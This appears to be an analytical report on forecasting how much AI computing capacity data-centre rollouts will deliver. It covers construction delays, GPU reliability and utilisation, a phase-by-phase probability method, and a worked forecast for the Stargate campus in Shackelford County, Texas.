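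A Texas law now requires applicants to prove that they control a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study, and SemiAnalysis reports that speculative requests have slowed. Reforms like this can lead to many withdrawals without reducing the number of GPUs the industry installs.

Signed agreements are better evidence, but they are useless for forecasting the next year or two. By August 2026, US developers had construction or supply agreements with utilities for 183 gigawatts and were still looking for power for another 600 gigawatts, according to Business Report. The US added about 11 gigawatts of data centres in 2025, and at that pace the signed capacity would take more than 16 years to build.

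Most of these counts also mix AI sites with ordinary cloud computing, and some include bitcoin mines. S&P Global's *Surging US data center power demand tests sustainability targets* (2026) puts the grid power supplied to US data centres in 2025 at about 64 gigawatts, including mines, while Goldman Sachs puts data-centre demand that year at 31 gigawatts. Mining has little effect on the lateness figures, though, as it made up only 0.5 of the 8 gigawatts in SynMax's September 2025 forecast of late capacity.

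Ordinary cloud sites matter more. Goldman Sachs' *Is There Enough Data Center Capacity for AI?* (2025) forecast that AI's share of the market would double to 30 percent within two years. Combined with Goldman's later forecast of growth from 31 to 66 gigawatts by 2027, that implies AI accounts for about 15 of the 35 extra gigawatts, or a little over 40 percent. This is a rough estimate because the two forecasts may not measure the market in the same way. Even so, a late gigawatt on one of these lists may well have been meant for services other than AI, such as email and video.

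None of the counts separates AI sites from other sites. AI sites could be on time more often, because their owners lose more money by waiting, or less often, because they need more power and newer cooling equipment.

### Which rate fits which stage

The most useful thing to know about a project is whether its promised date leaves enough time for the work that remains.

| What is known about the project | Share on time | Basis |
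|---|---|---|
| The date is earlier than the fastest comparable build | Close to zero | SynMax, 1 of 12 projects |
| The date is possible but faster than the median build | About 20% | SynMax, 8 of 39 projects |
| The date allows at least the median build time | About 85% of capacity | Subtraction from SynMax's totals |
| It is on a list and due within a year, progress unknown | 50–65% | SynMax and Sightline results, Goldman forecast |
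| It is on a list and due in the second year | About 50% | Goldman forecast |
| It has been announced without land, power or permits | No sound figure | – |

The 85 percent figure needs the most care, because it depends on a subtraction and on SynMax's private estimates of build times. Someone without those estimates can use the median of 18 months from land clearing to completion, but very large sites take longer. Epoch AI finds a median of 2 to 2.5 years from land clearing to a full gigawatt. It calls this rate unproven. It moved one site's projected date from the start to the end of 2028 because delays are more likely than speed-ups.

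SynMax's averages of 106 and 282 days suggest that late projects slip by three and a half to nine months. The delays at Abilene's first phase and Denton both fall within that range. The averages may be too low, because some late projects had not yet opened when SynMax measured them.

The risk that a project never opens is much less certain. Sightline counted nine cancellations among 777 projects, or about 1 percent, which is surely too low because developers rarely announce that they have given up. Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. SemiAnalysis's estimate for Texas implies that almost nine in ten gigawatts requested there will not be built as requested, but it covers grid applications and double-counts projects that moved elsewhere. The true risk for a publicly announced campus with no land or power could be almost anywhere between those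 two figures.

Separate on-time rates for experienced and first-time builders would help forecasters a great deal. First-time builders account for almost half of the US pipeline by capacity, according to BloombergNEF figures that Bryant cites. Sightline and SemiAnalysis both say these builders are late more often, but neither has published how much more.

No industry-wide count covers projects through to working GPUs. SynMax measures when construction is complete, and Sightline measures when a project comes online, which may mean little more than a live power connection. The on-time rates in the table therefore probably overstate how much GPU capacity is delivered on time.

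## How much work installed GPUs can do

A count of installed GPUs overstates how much computing a developer gets from them. Some GPUs fail their tests or sit idle as spares, and a large training run can stop when a single part breaks. The largest loss is that even a GPU working normally in training usually does less than half the arithmetic its specification allows.

A simple product converts the count into useful work:

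useful GPUs = installed GPUs × share accepted × availability × utilisation

The share accepted is the fraction of installed GPUs that pass their tests and go into service. Availability is the fraction of time a GPU in service can work. Utilisation is the arithmetic speed it achieves while working, as a fraction of its peak speed. Suppose, for illustration, that 95 percent of 100,000 installed GPUs go into service, that these can work 92 percent of the time, and that they reach 35 percent utilisation. The 100,000 GPUs would then do as much work as about 30,600 running constantly at peak speed.

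### Acceptance tests and spare machines

Before handing over a rack, suppliers run it under heavy load so that weak parts fail early, a process called burn-in. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, August 2025) reported that in the first GB200 racks, the copper backplane connecting the GPUs was still unreliable after extensive burn-in, and the tools for diagnosing its faults were poor. Even the most advanced operators could not yet do very large training runs on these racks.

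Oracle had been installing GB200s at Abilene for about two months by then. OpenAI could use them for smaller jobs, but a forecaster who counted them as ready for a leading training run would have been too early. OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (May 2026) describes a new network at Abilene and the company's other large GB200 clusters, which OpenAI had already used to train several models. The wait between the first racks and leading training runs was therefore less than a year.

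Operators rarely publish the share of GPUs that fail acceptance tests, and some faulty GPUs pass them. The hardest fault to find is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns wrong answers without reporting an error. Wan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*, found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool caught only about 70 percent of such cases. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report that seven faulty servers at Meta caused 37 interruptions through silent data corruption and related numerical errors, and that engineers took between several hours and several days to find each cause.

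Operators also hold machines back to replace those that fail. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study by the cluster-management software company Lablup, covers a cluster of 63 servers with eight B200 GPUs each. Its operators trained on 60 servers and kept three (4.8 percent) as spares. ByteDance needed only four spares (0.4 percent) for a test job on 1,024 servers. Small clusters need proportionally more spares, and the spares in Lablup's study were often machines the operators already distrusted.

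Being strict about which machines to use can raise availability. The *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025), which describes a small language model, reports 99 percent effective uptime on a cluster of thousands of GPUs, achieved partly by excluding every machine that had failed before. A forecaster who uses this figure should therefore assume that a smaller share of installed machines is accepted for use.

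Repairs later take more GPUs out of service. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 percent a month at IBM, with many failures requiring the vendor's help. If each repair took two weeks, 1 to 2.5 percent of the hardware would be out of service at any time.

### Interruptions and restarts

In most large training runs, all the GPUs work through each step together. If one fails, the others stop, and the run restarts from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of the model's state. Each interruption wastes the work done since that checkpoint, plus the time needed to replace the faulty machine and restart.

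The best-known record is from Meta's 2024 training run for Llama 3 405B, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s, or about one every three hours. The table compares that run with newer systems, assuming eight GPUs per server. The last column mostly shows "effective training time", the share of elapsed time in which a run makes progress.

| Job | GPUs | Period | Interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | Time spent training |
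|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 405B | Up to 16,384 H100 | 54 days, 2024 | 3.8 | – |
| ByteDance, 70-billion-parameter class model | 9,600 Hopper | 3 months, reported 2025 | – | Up to 97% |
| Lablup's cluster, 102-billion-parameter model | 480 B200 | 55 days, late 2025 | About 7 | 96.6%, including restarts |
| Meta, recurring language-model job | About 32,000, probably H100 | Reported 2026 | 2.3 | 95–97% |
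| Meta, test on a model with several trillion parameters | 98,000 H100 | Short test, reported 2026 | 6.5, assumed | 44% or 80%, calculated |

Meta's interruption rate fell by about 40 percent between Llama 3 and the 32,000-GPU job. The B200 cluster's rate was three times the newer Meta figure. That comparison rests on only 23 abnormal stops at one small cluster, but a higher rate is to be expected from a new chip. The team also had early software trouble because some of its tools did not yet support the B200. Even after it matures, newer hardware can still be less reliable than older hardware. H100s have memory errors about three times as often as the older A100s, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026).

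Lablup's 96.6 percent figure is the share of time that a 60-server job occupied the cluster, including time spent reloading and repeating work. Each abnormal stop lost 0.98 hours of training on average, and loading took another 33 minutes. Subtracting both leaves about 94 percent.

Larger jobs fare worse, because more machines can interrupt them and restarting takes longer:

availability = 1 − time lost per interruption ÷ time between interruptions

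Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes and take 10 minutes to recover, which leaves it training 44 percent of the time. Their method trains 12 copies of the model, each on 8,192 GPUs, and lets 11 continue while one recovers. This raises the share of time spent training to 80 percent.

Both percentages are calculated from a short test in which Meta's engineers deliberately shut down one copy. They seem pessimistic, because at the failure rate measured on Meta's 32,000-GPU job, a 98,000-GPU job would have a failure every 51 minutes rather than every 18. The old method would then achieve about 80 percent and the new one about 93 percent. Meta may have expected the larger cluster to be less stable. However, the 44 percent would be lower if it counted the time spent repeating work done since the last checkpoint.

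Availability depends on how a developer uses a site as well as on its hardware. Three 32,000-GPU jobs might lose 3 to 5 percent of their time, while a single job using all the same GPUs could lose 7 to 56 percent. Failures disrupt serving models to users less, because a failure usually affects only the servers that hold one copy of the model.

None of these figures accounts for a whole building going offline, as several at Abilene reportedly did in winter weather. A building that is offline for three days loses 10 percent of a month's computing, but less than 1 percent of a year's.

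### Network limits

GPUs also lose time waiting for data from one another. When the team using Lablup's cluster expanded its job from 16 servers to 60, training speed fell 22 percent, from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens a second (presumably per GPU). The slowdown lasted until engineers reorganised the work. The team also hit a storage bottleneck at 60 servers that had not appeared in tests on two to four.

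Slow communication between GPUs matters for rollouts that fill one building at a time. Meta's 98,000-GPU test used four buildings. Messages between buildings took 30 times as long to arrive as messages within a rack, and the links between buildings could carry only part of the traffic the GPUs could generate. Meta therefore kept each copy of the model inside one building and sent only less urgent data between buildings. A developer whose software can't divide the work this way may get little benefit from a second building for its largest job.

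Network faults can slow a job without stopping it. *MCCL* (2026) cites evidence that congestion slowdowns last 72 minutes on average. Better networks can avoid much of this loss. OpenAI's design spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths and stops using any path that fails. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow et al.) describes a faulty optical part that disconnected several links during a training run on 50,000 GPUs. The run slowed by about 25 percent for a minute and then recovered. With the previous network, losing the link between a GPU's server and its first switch would have crashed the job.

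### Peak and achieved speed

Low utilisation accounts for most of the gap between installed and useful GPU capacity. Chips spend time moving data and waiting for other chips, and many steps in a model can't keep every arithmetic unit busy. Developers usually report "model FLOP/s utilisation" (MFU), which counts only the arithmetic the model requires. Monitoring tools often report "GPU utilisation", the share of time a chip is doing anything at all, which can be much higher than MFU.

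| Job | GPUs | Number format | MFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, 2024 | 16,000 H100 | 16-bit | 41% |
| Benchmark of the same model, 2025 | 2,304 H100 | 16-bit | 54% |
| Same benchmark | 2,304 H100 | 8-bit | 43% |
| Meta's test, reported 2026 | 98,000 H100 | Unclear | 45.5% if 16-bit, 23% if 8-bit |
| xAI, probably spring 2026 | About 500,000, mixed | Unclear | About 11% |

The benchmark rows come from Patel and Nishball, who used Nvidia's own cluster and scripts, so the results show what is possible under good conditions. The 8-bit run has lower utilisation but is about 60 percent faster, because an H100's peak is twice as high for 8-bit numbers. DataCrunch, a cloud provider, lists peaks of 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for 8-bit. A utilisation figure is therefore meaningful only alongside the peak it refers to. Meta's test reached 450 trillion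 operations per second per GPU, which is about 46 percent of the 16-bit peak but about 23 percent of the 8-bit peak.

xAI's 11 percent figure comes from an internal memo reported by The Information, which also quotes a researcher at a rival company saying that most of xAI's competitors struggle to exceed 40 percent. At 11 percent, 500,000 GPUs do the work of 55,000 running at peak speed, compared with 200,000 at 40 percent. If the memo averaged over all of xAI's GPUs, the 11 percent may include chips that were idle between experiments, so it isn't directly comparable with the figure for a single training run.

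Better software raises a chip's utilisation after it is installed. In Patel and Nishball's benchmark of GPT-3, an older model, on 128 H100s, utilisation rose from 34 to 54 percent during 2024 with no change to the hardware. ByteDance's engineers made one production run 1.25 times as efficient while it was under way, and another 1.58 times. If Blackwell chips improve as the H100 did, those delivered early could do only about two thirds as much work in their first year as they do later.

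Blackwell's measured advantage over the previous generation was also smaller than its specifications imply. NVIDIA reported that 512 GPUs in GB200 racks were 2.2 times as fast as 512 Hopper GPUs at training Llama 3.1 405B, although their peak speed is 2.53 times as high. At the measured ratio, the full Abilene campus would do the training work of about 890,000 H100s, not the 1,019,000 implied by its peak speed. This was an early result, and software has had time to close the gap. But *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) found that the B300 was slower than the B200 on some image-processing work, and that speed-ups depend most on how mature the vendor's software is when a buyer installs the chips.

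### Losses from the site and from the user

The builder, chip supplier and operator are mainly responsible for failed acceptance tests, broken hardware, and power or cooling outages. The user's software largely determines utilisation. Responsibility for interruptions is shared, since a hardware fault may stop a job but the user's recovery software affects how much time is lost.

The causes can be hard to separate. Of 92 incidents with three common symptoms in ByteDance's large jobs, Wan and colleagues traced 45 to infrastructure and 47 to user code. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, 78 percent of interruptions came from hardware. ByteDance's engineers were changing their code constantly, which may explain part of the difference.

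The same site can therefore be worth much more to one user than to another. Tom's Hardware suggests that xAI struggled to train on Colossus 1 because the site mixes several chip generations. Anthropic, which now rents it, may get more work from the same GPUs, especially if it uses them to serve models. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Musk has since told his engineers that wasting GPUs is a firing offence.

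### Putting measured values into the example

The table still uses 100,000 installed GPUs but replaces the illustrative inputs with measured or calculated ones. The 95 percent in service comes from Lablup's 60 out of 63 servers, and the other inputs come from Meta. All the utilisation figures are relative to peak 16-bit throughput.

| Case | In service | Available | Utilisation | Useful GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
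| Illustrative inputs | 95% | 92% | 35% | 30,600 |
| Several jobs of up to 32,000 GPUs | 95% | 96% | 41% | 37,400 |
| One large job, with copies that recover separately | 95% | 80% | 45.5% | 34,600 |
| One large job that stops at every failure | 95% | 44% | 45.5% | 19,000 |

The illustrative result is a little low for a mature H100 cluster but reasonable for Blackwell. If Blackwell falls as far short of its peak as it did in Nvidia's benchmark, Llama 3's 41 percent utilization would become about 36 percent on Blackwell. A forecaster should use a lower value for the first months after delivery, when the hardware and software are new.

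### Avoiding double counting

A forecaster should apply each loss only once. If an operator's count of delivered GPUs includes only those that passed their tests, it already excludes the ones that failed. If a developer calculates utilisation by dividing all the arithmetic done in a run by the most the GPUs could have done over the whole period, the result already accounts for time lost to interruptions.

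Estimates of training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, usually account for utilisation, but H100-equivalents compare only peak speeds. To find how many operations a site could perform in three months, a forecaster has to multiply its H100-equivalents by an H100's peak speed, the number of seconds in that period, availability and utilisation.

Comparing two peak figures requires no correction for utilisation if both systems would lose a similar share of their peak performance. For example, the Abilene campus could supply about 40 percent of a training run that needs the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s. Applying 35 percent utilisation to Abilene alone would wrongly reduce that share to 14 percent.

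## How to forecast the capacity a single rollout will deliver

To forecast how many GPUs will be working at a site on a given date, one should estimate each phase separately and add up the estimates. Applying the same discount to the whole campus, such as halving every announced figure, gives a building with chillers on its roof the same odds of being ready as one that exists only on a site plan.

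1. Fix the unit, the state the GPUs must be in, the date, and which buildings count.
2. Split the plan into phases, each with its own size and due date.
3. Place each phase by stage, from announced to delivered, using the latest evidence.
4. Estimate the probability that the developer ever completes the phase for the user in question.
5. Estimate how late the phase could be if the developer does complete it.
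6. Adjust the sizes for growth in scope or newer chips.
7. Add up the phases, and work out a range that allows for causes of delay they share.
8. Update the forecast as evidence arrives, and score it once the date has passed.

Steps 4 and 5 are separate because waiting longer brings in late GPUs but not cancelled ones.

### The formula and a four-phase example

expected capacity at date T = sum over phases of (size × probability of completion × probability that slip ≤ T − due date)

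The last probability assumes that the developer eventually completes the phase. "T − due date" is the longest the phase can slip and still count. If the phase is due after T, this number is negative, and the phase counts only if it arrives early.

Suppose a developer plans four phases of 20,000 GPUs, and the forecast is for month 24. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Phase | Due | Ever completed | Slip short enough | Both | Expected GPUs |
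|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 6 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.950 | 19,000 |
| 2 | Month 12 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.855 | 17,100 |
| 3 | Month 18 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.525 | 10,500 |
| 4 | Month 24 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.100 | 2,000 |
| Total | | | | | 48,600 |

The expected total is 48,600 of the planned 80,000, or 61 percent. The four values in the "slip short enough" column come from a single curve, in which 20 percent of completed phases are on time, 70 percent are at most six months late, 95 percent at most a year late, and all of them at most 18 months late. Using one curve for every phase is a simplification, since later phases may go faster because the crews have had practice, or slower because earlier delays carry over.

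Of the 31,400-GPU shortfall, 18,000 comes from the chance that the developer never completes some phases, and 13,400 from the chance that phases finish late. The same inputs give a forecast of 58,250 GPUs at month 30 and 62,000 in the long run. A modest change in the target date can therefore change the forecast as much as a large change in the probabilities.

Switching to newer chips changes a rollout's computing power but not its GPU count. If the last two phases receive chips twice as fast as those in the first two, the expected 48,600 GPUs can do the work of 61,100 of the original kind. A possible expansion is best listed as an extra phase with its own low probability. For example, an optional fifth phase of 20,000 GPUs with a 10 percent chance of working by month 24 would add 2,000 GPUs to the expected total.

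### Phases that share a substation

The formula gives an average, and the range around it depends on whether the phases tend to fail together. Suppose phases 2, 3 and 4 all need the same new substation, which has an 85.5 percent chance of being ready in time. If it is ready, phase 2 is certain to be working by month 24, phase 3 has a 61 percent chance and phase 4 a 12 percent chance. If it isn't, none of the three can run. Each phase still has the same overall chance as before.

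| GPUs working at month 24 | Phases independent | Phases 2–4 share a substation | Phases open strictly in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.0% |
| 20,000 | 8.1% | 15.2% | 9.5% |
| 40,000 | 44.1% | 30.2% | 33.0% |
| 60,000 | 43.2% | 48.0% | 42.5% |
| 80,000 | 4.3% | 5.8% | 10.0% |
| Expected | 48,600 | 48,600 | 48,600 |
| Standard deviation | 14,300 | 16,900 | 19,300 |

Because three phases depend on the same substation, the chance of ending up with 20,000 GPUs or fewer roughly doubles, from 8 to 16 percent. The full 80,000 also becomes slightly more likely, since success with the substation helps all three phases at once. The last column shows the widest spread these probabilities allow, which occurs when no phase opens unless all the earlier ones have.

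The mean stays the same only because the original probabilities already included the risk of a late substation. A forecaster who had left it out would have to multiply the expected GPUs in phases 2 to 4 by 0.855, lowering the total to about 44,300.

### Choosing comparable projects

Forecasters usually start estimating the probabilities with reference-class forecasting. They find comparable past projects, note how many the developers finished and how late, and only then adjust for what is unusual about the new one. The method grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky on why people underestimate how long their own projects will take.

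The main difficulty is choosing the comparison group, because any data centre belongs to several. For example, Vantage promised the first of ten buildings at the Stargate campus in Shackelford County, Texas, by the end of 2026. When it held the ground-breaking in December 2025, the building was due in about a year, and 50 to 65 percent of listed projects due that soon arrive on time. But the date allowed at most 17 months from land clearing, slightly less than the median of 18, and only about 20 percent of projects with dates that tight were on time. Both rates are defensible, although the first is about three times the second.

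Comparison groups that closely resemble the project tend to be small. Occam Edge's *Confronting the Datacenter Delay Dilemma* compared 18 projects by how standardised their designs were. The six most standardised projects averaged about two months of delay, and four of them (67 percent) were on time. The six least standardised averaged about ten months, and two (33 percent) were on time. With so few projects in each group, this difference is not a strong reason to prefer standardised projects as the comparison for a campus of ten similar buildings.

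A forecaster can combine the on-time rate of a broad group with that of a narrow one by treating the broad rate as a fixed number of past cases. Suppose the broad rate is 60 percent, the forecaster counts it as ten cases, and one of five close comparisons was on time. The blended rate is (6 + 1) ÷ (10 + 5), or 47 percent. The choice of ten is a judgement, but writing it down keeps a few vivid examples from having too much influence on the forecast.

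There is also less data on data centres than on other kinds of construction. SynMax points out that the US government has published a monthly record of power-plant projects since 2015, but there is no equivalent for data centres. According to Latitude Media, QTS is unusual in publishing the status of its projects, and Stargate, Amazon, Meta and Vantage do not share their timelines. A base rate built from public statements therefore overrepresents the companies that make them.

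SynMax warns that forecasts based on older medians will predict dates that are too late, because builds sped up in 2025. SynMax sells a replacement for those medians, but the warning is reasonable.

Earlier buildings on the same campus are often the best comparison, since they share a builder, a design and a local workforce. For one site in its database, Epoch AI assumed that the fourth building would take 20 months from foundation to operation because the third had taken about that long. It had no such history for the fifth, so it added six months to the date for the fourth.

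### Land, power and permits

For the probability that a developer ever completes a phase, a useful filter is the rule from Knuhtsen and colleagues that a project should have at least two of land, power and permits. They count the following:

- Land, which can mean a purchase, a signed purchase agreement, a long lease, an exclusivity agreement or control through a shell company.
- A defined source of power, either a grid connection or generators that the developer has procured.
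- Permits for construction and, if the site will have its own generators, for their emissions.

They add that ordering slow equipment matters as well, because it requires deposits.

The filter sorts projects but doesn't assign them probabilities, and Knuhtsen and colleagues have not published how often projects that pass it get built. In the four-phase example, a forecaster might assign 0.90 to a phase with all three items, 0.75 to a phase with two and 0.50 to a phase with one. These numbers are guesses, and the forecaster should revise them as results come in.

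The test works better on phases than on whole campuses. *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) describes a campus that Nexus Data Centers is building for Anthropic south of Dallas. Nexus has signed leases and a $15 billion loan, and construction is well under way. But the campus will rely entirely on its own gas plant, which is meant to supply 1.6 gigawatts, and as of mid-November its only air permit covered 490 megawatts. The first third of the campus therefore has all three items, while the rest has no permit for its power and should get a lower probability.

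The items also can't replace one another, and two out of three isn't enough, because one missing item can stop the whole project. A lenient reader could have passed Project Jupiter in New Mexico because of its land and planned fuel cells, even though it had no gas to run them.

A power plant can have a permit without being under construction. Thomas counts 24 gigawatts of permitted on-site gas plants at Texas data centres, of which only about 3 gigawatts are operating or under construction.

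### What is known about the Shackelford site

In its August 2025 announcement, Vantage Data Centers planned 1.4 gigawatts for the campus and scheduled the first building "for delivery in the second half of 2026". Two news reports overstated this schedule. w.media's *Vantage Data Centers breaks ground on data center campus in Texas* (2025) reported that the first building would be in service by then, a much stronger claim than that it would be handed over to a tenant. Tom's Hardware applied the date to all 1.4 gigawatts. A forecaster relying on that article would have expected all ten buildings in the second half of 2026, although Vantage had scheduled only the first for that period.

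SynMax doubted even the one and considered 2027 more realistic. SynMax counted one building under way, but an image from 14 April 2026 suggests somewhat more progress. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* (2026) records steel going up for three buildings and roofing on one of them. OpenAI and Oracle denied any delay.

Vantage's own filings with the state fit SynMax's view better. On 29 June, Vantage registered the building that is furthest along (Building 5 to Vantage, but Building 1 to Epoch AI, which numbers the buildings in order of completion). The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2026) lists its completion date as 15 February 2027, and no other building has an earlier date.

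Filed dates are plans. Zabalist's *Vantage DC Abilene*, which tracks one of these filings, warns that they don't measure progress. Vantage may have filed a cautious date, or it may hand over some halls before the building is complete. The companies' denials could also be accurate if their contract has later dates than the press release. Still, February 2027 is 18.5 months after land clearing began, almost exactly the industry median. With less than four weeks of 2026 left, a reasonable estimate is a 10 percent chance that Vantage hands over a complete building by 31 December, and well under a 1 percent chance that such a building is full of working GPUs by then.

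Epoch AI allows six months for installation and commissioning, which puts the first building's full operation on 15 August 2027. Six months may be too long. Oracle installed 131,000 GPUs at Abilene in one summer, enough to fill more than two and a half buildings there. In Occam Edge's sample, commissioning took 1.1 months for the most standardised projects and 5.4 for the least. But the work could also take longer than six months, because Epoch AI expects Shackelford to use Nvidia's new Rubin chips, and the first Blackwell racks were troublesome. Epoch AI's dates for the later Abilene buildings were also about two to four months too early. These considerations roughly offset each other, so the forecast below centres on dates only two or three weeks later than Epoch AI's.

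All the buildings will depend on one gas plant. The power company VoltaGrid first had a permit for 709 megawatts, enough for three buildings at Epoch AI's estimate of about 200 megawatts of facility power each. The rest depended on a second permit, but in September Texas stopped issuing permits for data-centre gas plants for almost two months. The state granted the second permit on 19 November, as Thomas reported the next day, allowing 620 engines with a combined 2,582 megawatts. The governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, wants a longer pause on permits but has said she can't stop data centres that already have theirs.

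With this permit, the whole campus has all three items in the filter. The permit should raise the probability of completion most for the later buildings, because the first three buildings could have run on the earlier permit. It has less effect on timing, because VoltaGrid still has to install the engines.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

The forecast, dated 5 December 2026, is for the IT power of the buildings on Vantage's ten-building campus that will be fully operational for OpenAI on 31 December 2027. The dates come from Epoch AI's July 2026 schedule, and the probabilities are judgements based on the evidence above.

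| Building, in order of completion | Filed completion | Epoch AI's operating date | Ever completed | Slip short enough | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 February 2027 | 15 August 2027 | 98% | 90% | 88% |
| Second | 19 April 2027 | 19 October 2027 | 98% | 70% | 69% |
| Third | 18 May 2027 | 18 November 2027 | 98% | 60% | 59% |
| Fourth | 11 August 2027 | 11 February 2028 | 95% | 25% | 24% |
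| Fifth | 8 September 2027 | 8 March 2028 | 95% | 15% | 14% |
| Sixth | 4 October 2027 | 4 April 2028 | 95% | 10% | 10% |

The remaining four buildings have almost no chance of being ready. According to its filing with the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, Vantage planned to start one of them only in November 2026 and finish it in April 2028. This seems to conflict with Thomas's statement that Vantage is building all ten at once, though crews may have begun preparing the ground earlier.

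Adding the probabilities gives an expected 2.6 buildings, though the most likely number is three. At 140 megawatts each, the expected IT power is about 370 megawatts, compared with 420 in Epoch AI's schedule and 1,400 in the full plan. With the chips that Epoch AI assumes, 370 megawatts would power about 820,000 H100-equivalents.

A reasonable 80 percent range is one to four buildings, or 140 to 560 megawatts. The chance of landing in that range would be 97 percent if the buildings' delays were independent and 74 percent if the buildings opened strictly in order. The true chance is closer to 74 percent because the buildings share a gas plant, a builder and a chip supply. For the first building alone, the same slip curve gives a median opening date in early September 2027 and an 80 percent range from mid-May to the end of December.

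Two simplifications slightly affect the result. Epoch AI gives every building 140 megawatts, although they differ in size. According to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, the first building in the table has 344,796 square feet and the third has 453,385. If power is proportional to floor area, the first would have about 130 megawatts and the third about 170. The forecast also counts a building only once it is full, so OpenAI could have some GPUs running before the forecast includes any.

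Newer chips matter more for the later phases. In Epoch AI's schedule, each building from the sixth onwards has about a third more computing capacity than the earlier ones for the same electrical power, because Epoch AI assumes it will use faster chips. If the later buildings open a year late, they may have even faster chips, which would make up for a little of the lost time.

### Updating the forecast

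It helps to decide in advance which evidence would change the forecast. At Abilene, Building 3 had some of its chillers about eight months before it was fully operational. If Shackelford follows the same pattern, for its first building to be operating by mid-August 2027, it should have some of its chillers by about mid-December 2026.

Suppose an image from April 2027 shows none. The forecaster might judge that such an image is four times as likely if the building will miss the end-of-year deadline as if it will meet it. The 88 percent forecast equals odds of about 7.3 to 1, and dividing by four gives 1.8 to 1, or 65 percent. The forecaster should also lower the figures for the other buildings, but by less if the cause seems specific to this one.

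Gas engines on site would be a good sign for several buildings at once. A statement from Oracle that Shackelford is on schedule should move the forecast very little, because Oracle would probably say so even if the site were late. A figure for GPUs or megawatts delivered in its quarterly results would be much stronger evidence.

Forecasters should keep the original forecast on file with its date. If they keep only the latest version, they will look more accurate than they were, just as developers look more punctual when they quietly move a deadline.

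### Scoring

A common measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. In the four-phase example, suppose phases 1 and 2 are working at month 24 and phases 3 and 4 are not.

| Forecaster | Probabilities for the four phases | Average Brier score |
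|---|---|---|
| Uses the formula | 0.95, 0.855, 0.525, 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Gives every phase even odds | 0.50 each | 0.25 |
| Trusts the schedule | 1.00 each | 0.50 |

One rollout isn't enough to judge a forecaster, particularly when its four phases share a substation and so aren't independent tests. Over many rollouts, about 70 percent of the phases to which a good forecaster gives a 70 percent chance should arrive, and about 80 percent of results should fall inside the forecaster's 80 percent ranges.

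Scoring a forecast also requires an agreed record of what happened, which often isn't available on the day. Epoch AI's record of Abilene, for example, was once almost seven weeks behind Oracle's announcement. For Shackelford, a sensible rule would be to use Oracle's megawatt figure if it publishes one, and otherwise Epoch AI's record as it stands on 30 June 2028. The six-month wait should be long enough for late corrections.

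### Signs that the discounts are too harsh

If phases with a 50 percent forecast arrive 75 percent of the time, the forecaster has been too pessimistic. Total deliveries can also reveal pessimism. Suppose ten separate rollouts each had the four-phase forecast with a shared substation. Their average delivery should fall between about 38,000 and 59,000 GPUs 95 percent of the time, so an average above 59,000 would be a clear sign of pessimism. The test is less decisive if an event such as a chip shortage, or the sudden end of one, affected all ten.

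Final results take years, so earlier signs are useful. One is developers repeatedly reaching visible milestones, such as roofs and chillers, before the forecaster's assumed dates. Another is a careful tracker's forecast remaining steady, as SemiAnalysis's did for 2026. A steady forecast is mild evidence against heavily discounting projects the tracker has already vetted, but not against heavily discounting press releases.

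It is easy to make a forecast too pessimistic by counting the same delay twice. Epoch AI's dates for Shackelford already allow for delay, because they start from dates in filings, which are later than Vantage promised, and add six months. The average shift of 106 days for projects with tight but possible deadlines measures how far projects miss the dates on a project list, so it doesn't apply to dates that an analyst has already pushed back. Adding it would move the first building to 29 November 2027 and the second to February 2028, leaving one building at the end of 2027 where Epoch AI has three.

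A forecast can also be too low because its range stops at the announced total. Abilene ended up with at least 2.3 times the reported chip plan, so even a forecast with no discount would have been far too low.

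## What late delivery means for forecasts of total AI compute

A late building reduces the computing at its own site, but not necessarily the world's total, because the chips meant for it can go elsewhere. Forecasters can estimate the total by adding up data centres or by counting chips, and late delivery affects the two methods differently.

### Adding up sites and counting chips

A forecast that adds up individual sites shows where the computing is and who can use it, and construction plans extend the forecast several years ahead. But the planned totals can be implausible. The seven US Stargate sites would hold the equivalent of 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand*, which equals all the AI computing in the world at the end of 2025. Only the Abilene site was running when Epoch AI made the comparison.

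Lists of working sites have the opposite problem, because they omit most of the world's capacity. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimated that its dataset covered 10 to 20 percent of existing capacity. Epoch AI's newer database covered 26 percent in March 2026 and 44 percent by September. Using the growth in the database's total to measure growth in the world's capacity would have overstated the growth factor for those six months by about 70 percent.

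Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Nvidia has sold by combining the company's quarterly AI chip revenue with estimates of the price and mix of chip models. It then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell GPUs by October 2025. Nvidia accounts for over 60 percent of total computing power, and Google and Amazon for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip production*. Because there are so few companies to track, counting chips from sales misses much less than a list of sites does.

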